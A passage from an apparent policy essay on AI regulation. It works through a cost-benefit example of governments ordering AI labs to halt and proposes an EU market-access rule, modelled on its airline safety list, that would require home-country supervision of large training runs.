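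The two kinds of pressure can also reinforce each other. In the earlier example, a government with an expected loss of $200 billion refused to halt a lab because a halt cost $120 billion, and an order with a 50 percent chance of working would save only $100 billion. If the lab also risked losing its European customers and its chips, it would be less likely to defy the order. If that raised the chance of success to 70 percent, the order would save $140 billion, more than the cost of the halt, and the government would give it.

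Aviation offers a model for putting pressure on firms and their governments at once. The EU bans airlines it considers unsafe, and also every airline from countries whose aviation regulators it considers too weak. In June 2025, 142 of the 169 airlines on its list were there because of weak regulators. A similar rule for AI would let a lab sell in Europe only if a competent authority in its home country supervised its largest training runs. American labs would then have a commercial reason to lobby for a regulator in Washington, though the Trump administration would probably try tariffs before creating one.
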